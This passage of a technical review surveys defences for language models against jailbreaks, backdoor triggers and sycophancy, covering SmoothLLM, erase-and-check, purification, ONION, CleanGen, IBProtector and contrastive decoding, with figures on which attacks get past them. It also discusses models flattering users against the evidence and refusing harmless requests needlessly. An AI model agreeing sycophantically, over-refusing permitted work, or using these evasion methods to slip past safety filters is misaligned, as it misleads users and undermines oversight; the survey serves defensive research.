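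Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that answers the undamaged prompt if at least one altered copy gets a safe answer. They report that it restored normal performance on an instruction-following test and kept GCG's success on Vicuna at 0%. The rule as described can't have produced the 0% figure, because when a GCG suffix works on the original prompt and fails on the copies, the rule returns the harmful answer to the original. A defence that compared the runs would instead treat their disagreement as a sign of attack.

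Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the *k*-unstable assumption by changing more and more characters in GCG and PAIR attacks on 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at some value of *k*. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, it followed the curve

success(*k*) ≈ 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least *k* changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. This adds a factor of 1 − ε to the calculation of α, which then gives a lower bound. In their worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05, which the curve reaches at *k* = 6, and they suggest ten copies to make the defence succeed at least 95% of the time. For their example prompt of 240 characters, α is at least 0.93, and a vote of ten copies would be safe more than 99.99% of the time.

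That figure is too optimistic if some suffixes withstand damage better than others, because the curve is an average over many attacks. Suppose 5% of suffixes survived any amount of damage and the rest always failed. The average success rate would be 5%, and using more copies would not reduce it. The constant 0.013 in the curve might reflect a few such suffixes, or errors by the judge. The curve also describes only the attacks that Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured, so the certificate is better read as a prediction about similar attacks than as a guarantee against new ones.

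### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. If an attacker has added tokens to a harmful request, deleting exactly those tokens makes the request easier for a safety filter to recognise. The added tokens aren't known in advance, so erase-and-check tries every deletion of a permitted kind, running the filter on the full prompt and on each remainder. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Otherwise, it passes the original prompt to the target model unchanged.

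The simplest version defends against suffixes of up to *d* tokens:

1. Take a harmful request *P* that the filter flags, and let an attacker append any suffix of at most *d* tokens.
2. The defence checks the received prompt with its last 0, 1, 2, …, *d* tokens deleted. One of these deletions removes exactly the suffix and leaves *P*.
3. The filter flags *P*, so the defence rejects the prompt.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the suffix, so it also covers adaptive attacks. If the filter is random, the defence rejects the attacked prompt at least as often as the filter flags *P*. Bhatt and colleagues' theorem on the limits of sanitizers doesn't apply, because erase-and-check can reject a prompt.

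Erase-and-check handles the missing original by testing every candidate, one of which must be the clean prompt if the attack has the assumed form. It rejects the prompt if any candidate is flagged as harmful. This rule is essential because, as Kumar and colleagues show, a majority vote over the same candidates could guarantee protection only against suffixes of up to half the maximum deletion length. They can accept a single flag because a user gains nothing by making a harmless prompt look harmful. The rule would be less safe against indirect injections, where a third party might want the assistant to reject a legitimate document.

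The guarantee holds if the attack is no longer than *d* tokens, its tokens follow the pattern that the deletions cover, and the filter recognises the bare harmful request. Because of the last condition, Kumar and colleagues could measure the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks. Llama 2, instructed to act as the filter, recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained as a classifier, recognised all 120 of its test requests. Its training examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so this result may not hold for other kinds of harmful request.

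### The number of checks and false alarms

The number of checks depends mainly on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The counts in the table are for a prompt of *n* = 36 tokens: a 16-token request (the average length in the tests) and 20 attack tokens. The defence may delete up to 20 tokens, and the counts include the check of the full prompt.

| Where the attack may be | What the defence deletes | Checks | Approximate growth |
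|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 | *d* |
| In one inserted block | Every unbroken block of 1 to 20 tokens | 531 | *nd* |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of 1 to 20 tokens | About 55 billion | *nᵈ* |

Defending against two inserted blocks takes roughly (*nd*)² checks. Defending against scattered tokens soon becomes impractical. Even with DistilBERT as the filter, deleting up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per harmless prompt. Some later defences for agents need far fewer checks because they delete one whole source at a time, such as an email.

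Each check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. If every check had an independent error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%, in 21 checks and 99.5% in 531. Deletion can also cause a false alarm by removing the words that made a prompt harmless. For example, deleting the last few tokens of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill a".

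In practice, the errors are not independent, because the remainders share most of their text. When the defence deleted up to 20 tokens from the end, it wrongly rejected about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 2% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT did equally well when the defence deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt, probably because its training included shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as the number of deletions grew. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, which were simple requests, such as to explain supply and demand. Prompts on sensitive subjects would probably cause more false alarms.

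Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that check only some of the remainders and give no guarantee. GCG suffixes optimised against the DistilBERT filter always evaded it when it checked only the full prompt. Checking a random 30% of the remainders raised detection above 90%. A 30% sample would usually miss the one remainder that matches the original request, so the filter must also have flagged many remainders that were only close to it. Another version repeatedly deleted the token whose removal made the prompt look most harmful. It detected over 94% of the attacks in nine steps and wrongly rejected less than 4% of harmless prompts.

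### Reworded requests and fluent attacks

Both guarantees apply only when the attacker adds text to a harmful request and leaves the request intact. If the attacker rewords the whole request as a story or a professional question, deleting text can't recover the original request, because the prompt never contained it. SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't apply either, since there is no separate suffix and a few wrong letters seldom change what a story means. Erase-and-check could in principle treat a role-play wrapped around an intact request as two inserted blocks, but these are often hundreds of tokens long, so it would need a very large number of checks.

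Pratap and colleagues tested both defences on 100 fluent jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, using six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four models refused every prompt, Phi-4 complied with 24% and Granite 4.1 with 56%, so average compliance was 13.3%. With SmoothLLM, using ten copies and swapping 10% of the characters, the average was 15.2%. Compliance fell from 56% to 49% on Granite, which could be chance, and rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the damage left the request understandable but weakened the cues that normally lead Phi-4 to refuse, much as paraphrasing did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The rise has a *p*-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence when the study makes 30 such comparisons. It is clearer that SmoothLLM gave no overall benefit, particularly as nobody had adapted the prompts to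 it.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) also tested a defence that votes over several answers, along with four other lightweight defences, on open models of up to 7 billion parameters. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with extended chains of reasoning consistently got past them.

Pratap and colleagues' results for erase-and-check are harder to interpret, because their test seems to have used a different procedure from the one Kumar and colleagues define. They report an average attack success of 13.2% whether the program deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, almost the same as without a defence. In 283 of 1,800 records, every shortened version counted as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues' method would have rejected all 283, but 91 were still successful jailbreaks. Attack success also rose from 0%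 to 11% on DeepSeek-R1, although Kumar and colleagues' method can only turn answers into refusals.

Erase-and-check did much better against fluent attacks in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). It was the strongest defence tested there against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, and PAIR attacks adapted to it succeeded only 2% to 12% of the time. The guarantee doesn't explain this, since PAIR can reword the whole request. More likely, the filter recognised many of the fluent prompts or their remainders as harmful, and one flag was enough to reject them. Rejecting a prompt after one flag would also explain why the defence made the models significantly less helpful.

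## Purifying inputs: image denoising, text repair and backdoor triggers

SmoothLLM sends damaged prompts to the target model without repairing them first. Purification aims to remove an adversarial change from an input while keeping its meaning, often by adding random noise and then using a trained model to restore a plausible original. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers, because an attacker can make a classifier choose the wrong label by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

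### DiffPure

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use one to clean images. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. The program mixes the received image *x*ₐ with random noise ε, giving *x*(*t*\*) = √α(*t*\*) *x*ₐ + √(1 − α(*t*\*)) ε. As *t*\* rises from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 towards 0, so a larger *t*\* means more noise.
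2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, each partly random.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The diffusion model learns only from clean images, so the defence needs no examples of attacks. Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images never grows as noise increases. Enough noise therefore hides the attack, but it also hides the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. A good *t*\* is large enough to hide the attacker's small changes but small enough to keep the main shapes.

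The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. With *t*\* = 0.1, the classifier correctly labelled 89.0% of unattacked images and 70.6% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The best comparable classifier trained on attacked images scored 65.2%. When the denoising steps contained no randomness, DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell to 39.9%, so much of its apparent strength came from randomness. Randomness can make an attack harder to compute without making the classifier more reliable.

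### Why blocked gradients can look like robustness

Most strong attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a wrong label more likely. If a defence makes the gradients useless, these attacks fail even though images that fool the classifier still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced this problem to three causes. A defence may include a step with no usable derivative, act at random, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

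An attacker can often get around these obstacles with an approximation. For example, a purifier's output is close to its input, so the attacker can run the purifier as usual but ignore it when calculating gradients. If the purifier is random, the attacker can average the gradients over many runs. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Against PixelDefend, an early purifier that also used a generative model, the attacks reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also list signs of obfuscated gradients, such as attacks that work better without gradients than with them, or that sometimes fail even when the attacker can change the image without limit.

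Nie and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake by computing gradients through the whole purifier. Storing every denoising step would have taken too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradients by solving a further equation numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint method weakened the attack, which they attribute to the numerical solver. They computed gradients directly, using a shorter version of the purifier where the full one didn't fit in memory, and averaged them over random runs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack for four defences.

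| Defence | Attack ignores the purifier when calculating gradients | Attack calculates gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

With an accuracy of 46.8%, DiffPure no longer beats training on attacked images. Its accuracy was much higher, at 79.5%, when the limit applied to the total change in the image instead of to each colour value. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. It describes an attack that computes the full gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes a lot of computation but avoids overestimating the defence's robustness.

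Tests of language models can go wrong in the same way, because a low attack success rate, such as GCG's against SmoothLLM, may mean only that the search for an attack failed.

### Repairing text

Pixel brightness is a quantity, so adding a little noise to every pixel leaves an image nearly the same. Text consists of separate tokens, and no word is a slightly noisier version of another. Changing a single letter, as from "not" to "now", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, but adding noise to those numbers generally produces a list that matches no token. Attacks on text also differ from attacks on images, because the attacker replaces a few whole words instead of changing every word a little.

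Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, use masking as the noise. Their defence makes several copies of a text and hides random words or inserts extra blanks in each. A masked language model such as BERT, trained to predict missing words from their context, fills the gaps. A classifier then scores each repaired copy, and the defence averages the scores. If an attacker has replaced "dull" with an odd synonym, the defence will hide the synonym in some copies, and the model will probably fill the gap with a more usual word.

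They tested the defence against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, guided by the classifier's scores. The table gives accuracy under attack on IMDB film reviews, classified as positive or negative, and AG's News items, classified into four categories.

| Texts | Replacements available per word | BERT alone | With purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% |
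| Film reviews | 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% |
| News items | 12 | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| News items | 50 | 19.4% | 34.9% |

Purification lowered accuracy on unattacked text by only 1.1 points on reviews and 1.4 on news. But with 50 replacements per word, accuracy on attacked reviews was about chance. Results were weaker on news, perhaps because the news items average 40 words and the reviews 220, which left the model less context for repair. The repair may not account for the whole gain, because Li, Song and Qiu trained one BERT model both to fill gaps and to classify, and included perturbed inputs in the training. Random masking also makes the scores vary between queries, and an attacker who averaged them over repeated queries might do better. Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, later reported success with masking and refilling against misspellings as well as substituted words.

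A large language model can also rewrite the damaged text directly, as *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) proposes. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested a version called self-denoising, in which a model repairs its own instruction before following it. They damaged the instructions for three classification tasks, either by misspelling words or by substituting others, and chose the changes that hurt accuracy most. Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large then received a few examples of repaired text and a request to undo the damage. The measure was the share of accuracy lost:

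performance drop = 1 − (accuracy with the damaged instruction / accuracy with the original)

Without repair, the average drop was 7.7% for misspellings and 17.4% for substitutions. Self-denoising cut these to 1.6% and 13.0%, an overall reduction of 41.7%. Repeating the repair up to five times raised the reduction to 44.3%, and fine-tuning the repairing model as well raised it to 59.2%. Misspellings are easier to undo because the intended word is usually still recognisable, whereas a substitution can leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning.

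Agrawal and colleagues also tried replacing the important words in an instruction with whatever made the text most probable. This increased the damage by 16.3%, so the most probable wording is a poor guide to the original. Their tests also used trusted instructions with meaningless damage, not planted requests, which a faithful repair, like a faithful paraphrase, would leave intact.

### Backdoor triggers and ONION

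A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some training examples and pairs them with a chosen output. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. The clean prompt is that input without the trigger, but the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that don't fit. Their defence uses the language model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole sentence, then deletes each word in turn and measures the perplexity *p*ᵢ of the remainder. The suspicion score of word *i* is

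*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ.

A high score means the sentence becomes much more probable without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

Take the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", in which "cf" is the trigger. Suppose that the language model gives "cf" a probability of 1/100,000, the next word 1/100 because the context no longer makes sense, and each of the other five words 1/20. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so

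*p*₀ = (20⁵ × 100,000 × 100)^(1/7) ≈ 85.

Without "cf", each of the six remaining words has a probability of 1/20, so the perplexity is 20 and the suspicion score is 85 − 20 = 65. Without "really", the perplexity rises to about 108, because the improbable words make up a larger share of the shorter sentence, and the score is 85 − 108 = −23. With a threshold of 30, ONION would delete "cf" and keep "really".

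Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five kinds of inserted trigger on three datasets. It lowered attack success by 56 percentage points on average, and accuracy on clean text by about one point. For one rare-word attack on BERT in a film-review task, ONION removed the trigger from 76% of the attacked sentences. The attack still succeeded on 18% of the sentences where the trigger was removed, and on all of those where it remained. ONION did worse when the trigger was a complete sentence. On the same film-review task, that attack's success rate fell only from 100% to about 76%, presumably because deleting a single word from a fluent sentence doesn't make the text much more probable.

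ONION also deletes some harmless rare words, such as "soccer" in one film review. A sentiment classifier can usually do without them, but an assistant may need an unusual name or an invoice number. Long texts are also a problem because the method needs a separate perplexity calculation for each word, and *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION couldn't stop attacks on document-length reviews.

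### Triggers that leave no improbable word

An attacker can defeat ONION by choosing a trigger that isn't an inserted word. *Hidden Killer* (2021), by several of the same researchers, uses sentence structure as the trigger. The attacker rewrites training examples in an uncommon form, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a short main clause, and the model learns to react to that form. These attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time. Every word fits its context, so no single deletion makes the sentence much more probable. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) confirms that ONION performs poorly against such attacks. Researchers still use the attack as a standard test, as in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

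Style can be a trigger too. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry, succeeds more than 90% of the time and strongly resists ONION. Qi and colleagues themselves say ONION is also weak against substituted words and inserted sentences that suit their context.

Paraphrasing works better than deletion against syntactic triggers, because it changes a sentence's form and keeps its meaning. *Hidden Killer* proposed two versions, one that translates the text into another language and back, and one that changes its sentence structure. (The jailbreak defence called backtranslation is a different method.) According to *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), these rewrites removed a considerable number of syntactic triggers. A backdoor triggered by a subject, such as any mention of a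 certain company, would survive paraphrasing, as the role-play in a jailbreak often does.

*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that leaves the input unchanged and adds correctly solved examples of the same task to the prompt. The examples counteract the trigger's influence, and the defence outperformed existing ones in most of the paper's tests. It works on models that users can reach only through a web service, but the defender must know the task and have clean examples of it.

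### Comparing with a reference model

The defender can also keep the prompt and change the model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run the suspect model beside a reference model that the same attacker hasn't compromised. The reference may be less capable. In the experiments it was a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 2,000 public examples. The suspect model proposes four tokens at a time, and the defence computes a suspicion score for each:

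*s*ₜ = *P*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens) / *P*ref(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)

If a token's score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and everything after it, inserts the reference model's prediction, and resumes generation with the suspect model. A token with a probability of 0.9 in the suspect model and 0.03 in the reference model scores 30, so CleanGen replaces it. If the reference probability were 0.3, the score would be 3 and the token would stay.

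CleanGen reduced attack success from between 20% and 77% to between 0% and 3% across five backdoors in 7-billion-parameter models. Answer quality on MT-Bench hardly changed, and generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average. On harmless prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. Attack success was also at most 5% when the reference model had a backdoor from a different attack. If both models share the same backdoor, as could happen if they were trained on the same poisoned data, both may favour the attacker's tokens and the scores may stay low.

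Because no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen's threshold lets it replace a token only if the reference model gives that token a probability of 5% or less. An attack whose chosen output consists of plausible words, such as "yes" instead of "no", might therefore go undetected. CleanGen may also replace a correct answer from a capable model if the weaker reference model gives it a low probability.

### Learned purifiers: IBProtector and MANATEE

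All the purifiers so far follow a rule that someone wrote or use a general model for the repair. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, train a small model to decide which parts of a jailbreak prompt the target should see. Their defence, IBProtector, gives each token a probability of being kept and replaces the others with full stops. It starts from this objective:

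minimise α *I*(*X*; *X*sub) − *I*(*Y*; *X*sub)

*X* is the received prompt, *X*sub is the shortened one, and *Y* is the response the defender wants, which is a refusal for an attack and a normal answer for a harmless question. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards discarding as much of the prompt as possible, the second rewards keeping whatever leads to the right response, and α sets the balance between them.

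Mutual information is hard to compute for long texts, so the training uses substitutes. One penalty keeps the probabilities near 0.5, and another discourages scattered fragments. A third term measures how well the target model predicts the desired response from the shortened prompt, and how far its predictions move from those it makes on the full prompt. IBProtector removes the disguise around a harmful request, rather than the request itself, so that the target model can detect the request and refuse. Like paraphrasing, it therefore depends on the target model's safety training.

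Liu and colleagues compared IBProtector with SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing, and the table gives the attack success rates. They trained IBProtector on PAIR and GCG prompts, so the mixture of three other attacks (AutoDAN, ReNeLLM and GPTFuzz) is a fairer static test than either of those.

| Attack | Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
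| GCG, static | Vicuna-13B | 82.5% | 24.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| PAIR, static | Vicuna-13B | 87.5% | 68.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Three other attacks, static | Vicuna-13B | 88.6% | 81.1% | 49.2% | 18.9% |
| PAIR, adaptive | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 96% | 86% | 52% |
| PAIR, adaptive | Llama-2-7B | 52% | 52% | 44% | 36% |

IBProtector did best or tied for best in every row, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded against Vicuna about half the time. The attacker needed an average of 15.6 rounds of revision, compared with 6.1 against the undefended model. The test allowed at most 20 rounds, so an attacker given more rounds might have succeeded more often. Semantic smoothing did far worse here than in the tests by Ji and colleagues, where adaptive PAIR succeeded 34% of the time on Vicuna. The difference shows how much these figures depend on the attacker's set-up.

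On ordinary trivia questions, Vicuna answered 96.5% with IBProtector and 97.8% without it. These figures count all answers that weren't refusals, whether or not they were right, and replacing parts of a prompt with full stops could well remove a detail that matters. Training IBProtector requires gradients from the target model, although a version trained on Vicuna reduced successful attacks on other models, including GPT-4.

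*MANATEE* (2026) returns to diffusion, but applies it to a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes while reading a prompt. These are continuous, so adding and removing small amounts of noise makes sense again. The defence learns the score function of hidden states from harmless prompts. For a hidden state *h* with probability density *p*(*h*), this is

∇ log *p*(*h*),

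the direction in which *h* would become more typical of harmless prompts. When a state looks abnormal, a diffusion process moves it in that direction. The training needs no harmful examples, and the language model itself stays the same.

In tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, MANATEE reduced attack success by up to 100% on certain datasets while preserving performance on harmless inputs. The 100% figure is the best case and tells us little about the effect on a typical attack. The method also assumes that harmful prompts produce unusual hidden states, which could fail for a fluent jailbreak with ordinary hidden states or a legitimate but rare request with unusual ones. An attacker with the model's weights could also search for prompts that still work after the correction. Testing that properly would require gradients through the whole diffusion process, as it did for DiffPure.

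## Neutral versions of leading questions: contrastive decoding against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user suggests even when the evidence contradicts it. It needs no attacker, because the unwanted influence is the user's own framing of the question. The clean prompt is a neutral version of that question. Some people already write one themselves. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user recommends asking about the benefits and drawbacks of a food without hinting at the answer you would like. A language model can also reword the question automatically. Developers can instead train a model in advance on neutral and leading versions of the same questions, but rewording works without retraining.

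### Combining the two runs

*Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. The system instructs a language model to remove suggestive and emotional wording from every question, so it doesn't have to detect which ones are leading. Given "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't", the language model should return only the first sentence. It should return an already neutral question unchanged.

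The vision-language model then processes the image twice, once with each version of the question. Before producing a token, it gives every possible token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The method combines the scores from the two runs:

combined score = (1 + *a*) × neutral score − *a* × leading score

If *a* is 0, the model answers the neutral question. Larger values push the answer further from whatever the leading wording made more likely. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses each token from the difference between two sets of scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the original form, in which the two sets come from a strong model and a weak one.

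Suppose the image does contain a dog. The neutral question gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, while the leading question gives them 0.5 and 2.5. With *a* = 1, the combined scores are:

- yes: 2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.5
- no: 2 × 1 − 2.5 = −0.5

If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 73% with the neutral question, 12% with the leading one and 98% with the combined scores. Combining the scores makes the model much more confident than the neutral question alone does.

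Zhao and colleagues also increase *a* when the two runs disagree more. A filter removes tokens whose original probability was far below that of the model's top choice, because subtraction could otherwise promote a nonsensical token that scored very low in the leading run. A last step is meant to reduce the influence of emotional questions, but as printed it multiplies every token's probability by the same factor and then rescales them to sum to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

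### Results on images and text

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on questions to which GPT-4 had added false hints. The table gives accuracy on the hardest part of POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in an image, and on RealworldQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes.

| Model | POPE, neutral | POPE, leading | POPE, leading with contrast | RealworldQA, neutral | RealworldQA, leading | RealworldQA, leading with contrast |
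|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2% | 49.0% | 85.6% | 52.1% | 10.7% | 51.8% |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8% | 57.0% | 87.6% | 63.7% | 9.2% | 47.7% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8% | 59.0% | 78.6% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6% | 70.9% | 84.8% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 54.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0% | 51.5% | 79.9% | 55.7% | 32.2% | 42.8% |

The method undid nearly all the damage from leading questions on POPE, but three models stayed 8 to 16 points below their accuracy on neutral questions on RealworldQA. Using the benchmark's own neutral questions instead of machine-reworded ones would have added between 0.1 and 4.9 points on POPE. Answers took 20% to 37% longer with the method.

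Some of the improvement is unrelated to sycophancy. On MME, a broader test of image understanding, the method raised accuracy on leading questions from 16% to 82%, but also on neutral questions from 63% to 80%. If rewording leaves a neutral question unchanged, both runs produce the same score *s*, and the formula returns (1 + *a*)*s* − *as* = *s*, so the contrast has no effect. The 17-point gain on neutral questions may have come from rewording that did change them, or from the filter, since the baseline picked tokens at random according to their probabilities and could benefit from losing the improbable ones.

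The main tests also favour the method because every hint in them was false. Moving away from the hint was always right, which may be why some models did better on the leading questions than on the neutral ones. Zhao and colleagues report only minor drops in performance when the hints were correct.

Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used the same formula with *a* = 1 on six text models. One task was to decide whether a review was positive or negative. They misled the models either with a remark such as "I'm pretty sure it's positive" or by adding fabricated details about the review to the question. On film reviews, the remark cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 93.3% to 36.0%, and the contrast restored it to 91.8%. Fabricated details cut accuracy to 44.2%, and the contrast raised it only to 61.8%.

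The difference probably arises because the language model is instructed to preserve the question's premise as far as possible when rewording it. The fabricated details therefore stay in both versions, and subtraction can't remove them. Llama-3-70B was harder to mislead, and on film reviews with fabricated details, contrastive decoding lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 85.6%.

In one comparison, most of the benefit came from rewording the question. On business reviews with fabricated details, Llama-2-7B scored 57.1% with the leading question, 75.6% with the neutral question and 76.7% with contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding added more in Zhao and colleagues' tests. On the hardest part of POPE, the F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms, was 77.4 with rewording alone and 84.3 with contrastive decoding as well.

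### System 2 Attention

In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) have Llama-2-70B-chat extract everything in the prompt except the user's opinion, then answer from this rewritten prompt alone. This corresponds to *a* = 0. The method doesn't need access to the model's scores, so it also works on models available only through a web service.

They tested it on 200 trivia questions, most of them with a remark that suggested an answer or doubted the right one. Accuracy was 62.8% with the original prompts and 80.3% with the rewritten ones, close to the model's 82.0% on the true neutral questions. Telling the model to answer without bias, with no rewriting, gave 71.7%. When the prompt contained both the original and the rewritten text, accuracy was 74.5%, so the opinion still influenced answers when the model could read it.

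When the user suggested the right answer, the original prompt did better than the neutral question, and System 2 Attention lost that advantage. Weston and Sukhbaatar warn that the rewriting may discard text that mattered. Another of their tests may show this. The model commented on an argument that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written, and GPT-4 rated how neutral the comments were. System 2 Attention scored 3.82 out of 5, above the 3.0 for the true neutral prompt, perhaps because it had also toned down the argument itself, in which case the user would get comments on a milder argument than the one they submitted.

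*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) avoids this risk by leaving the user's question unchanged. Its prompt also includes ten fixed examples of step-by-step counterfactual reasoning about leading questions, and these examples significantly reduced sycophancy.

### Varying the safety prompt: Self-CD and ROSE

Two related methods keep the question the same and vary the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Self-CD, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, tries to reduce needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to kill a Python process. It runs the question with a system prompt that emphasises safety, giving scores *y*, and without one, giving scores *y*′. The final scores are

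*y* − α(*y* − *y*′).

This is the sycophancy formula with *a* = α − 1, *y*′ as the neutral scores and *y* as the leading ones. Shi and colleagues recommend α = 2.5, which means 2.5 times the scores without the safety prompt minus 1.5 times the scores with it. Across eight models, the average refusal rate on the harmless questions in XSTest fell from 37.2% to 4.8%. Leaving out the safety prompt reduced it only to 20.5%, so the subtraction did much more than cancel the prompt's effect. Four models' answers to harmful questions remained about as safe as before. At α = 3, Llama-2-7B's refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 10.0% back to 17.2%.

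ROSE has the opposite aim. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, make a model safer by subtracting its scores under a reverse prompt, which tells it to be harmful:

combined score = score with safe prompt − α × score with reverse prompt

ROSE uses the reverse prompt as a deliberately bad reference, not as a clean prompt, and was most effective when that prompt made the model behave worst. ROSE raised safety scores by up to 14 points on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

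Unlike the sycophancy formula, ROSE uses weights that don't add up to 1. Where the two prompts produce the same score, the result is 1 − α times that score. At α = 0.5, the setting for written answers, this halves the scores but keeps their order. At α = 1.1, it multiplies them by −0.1, which reverses their order and probably explains why performance fell at that setting. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the handwritten prompts with a pair optimised on 600 generated examples, and improved safety by about another 7%.

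In all these methods, the developer controls both system prompts, and the user's question stays intact, whereas a neutral rewording of the question can lose part of what the user said.

### When the user's remark is evidence

The difference between the leading and neutral runs is pure bias only if the rewording removed no information. Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache? I don't think I should, because I have a stomach ulcer." A language model that treats the second sentence as opinion will keep only the first when it rewords the prompt. If the scores are the same as in the dog example (2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" without the remark, 0.5 and 2.5 with it), the combined scores are again 3.5 and −0.5, and the model recommends a drug that can make an ulcer bleed. The same numbers gave the right answer about the dog, so a defence that uses only the scores can't distinguish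 the two cases. The neutral question alone would also give the wrong answer, but with 73% confidence instead of 98%.

The formula multiplies any error in the neutral scores by 1 + *a*, so it amplifies mistakes introduced by the rewording. With *a* = 1, a rewording mistake that lowers the score for "yes" by 1 lowers the combined score by 2. If the model makes the same error in both runs, the combined score falls by only 1, because the subtraction cancels the rest. Increasing *a* when the runs disagree, as Zhao and colleagues do in their vision-language method, amplifies rewording mistakes further, since the runs may disagree most when the rewording has dropped something important.

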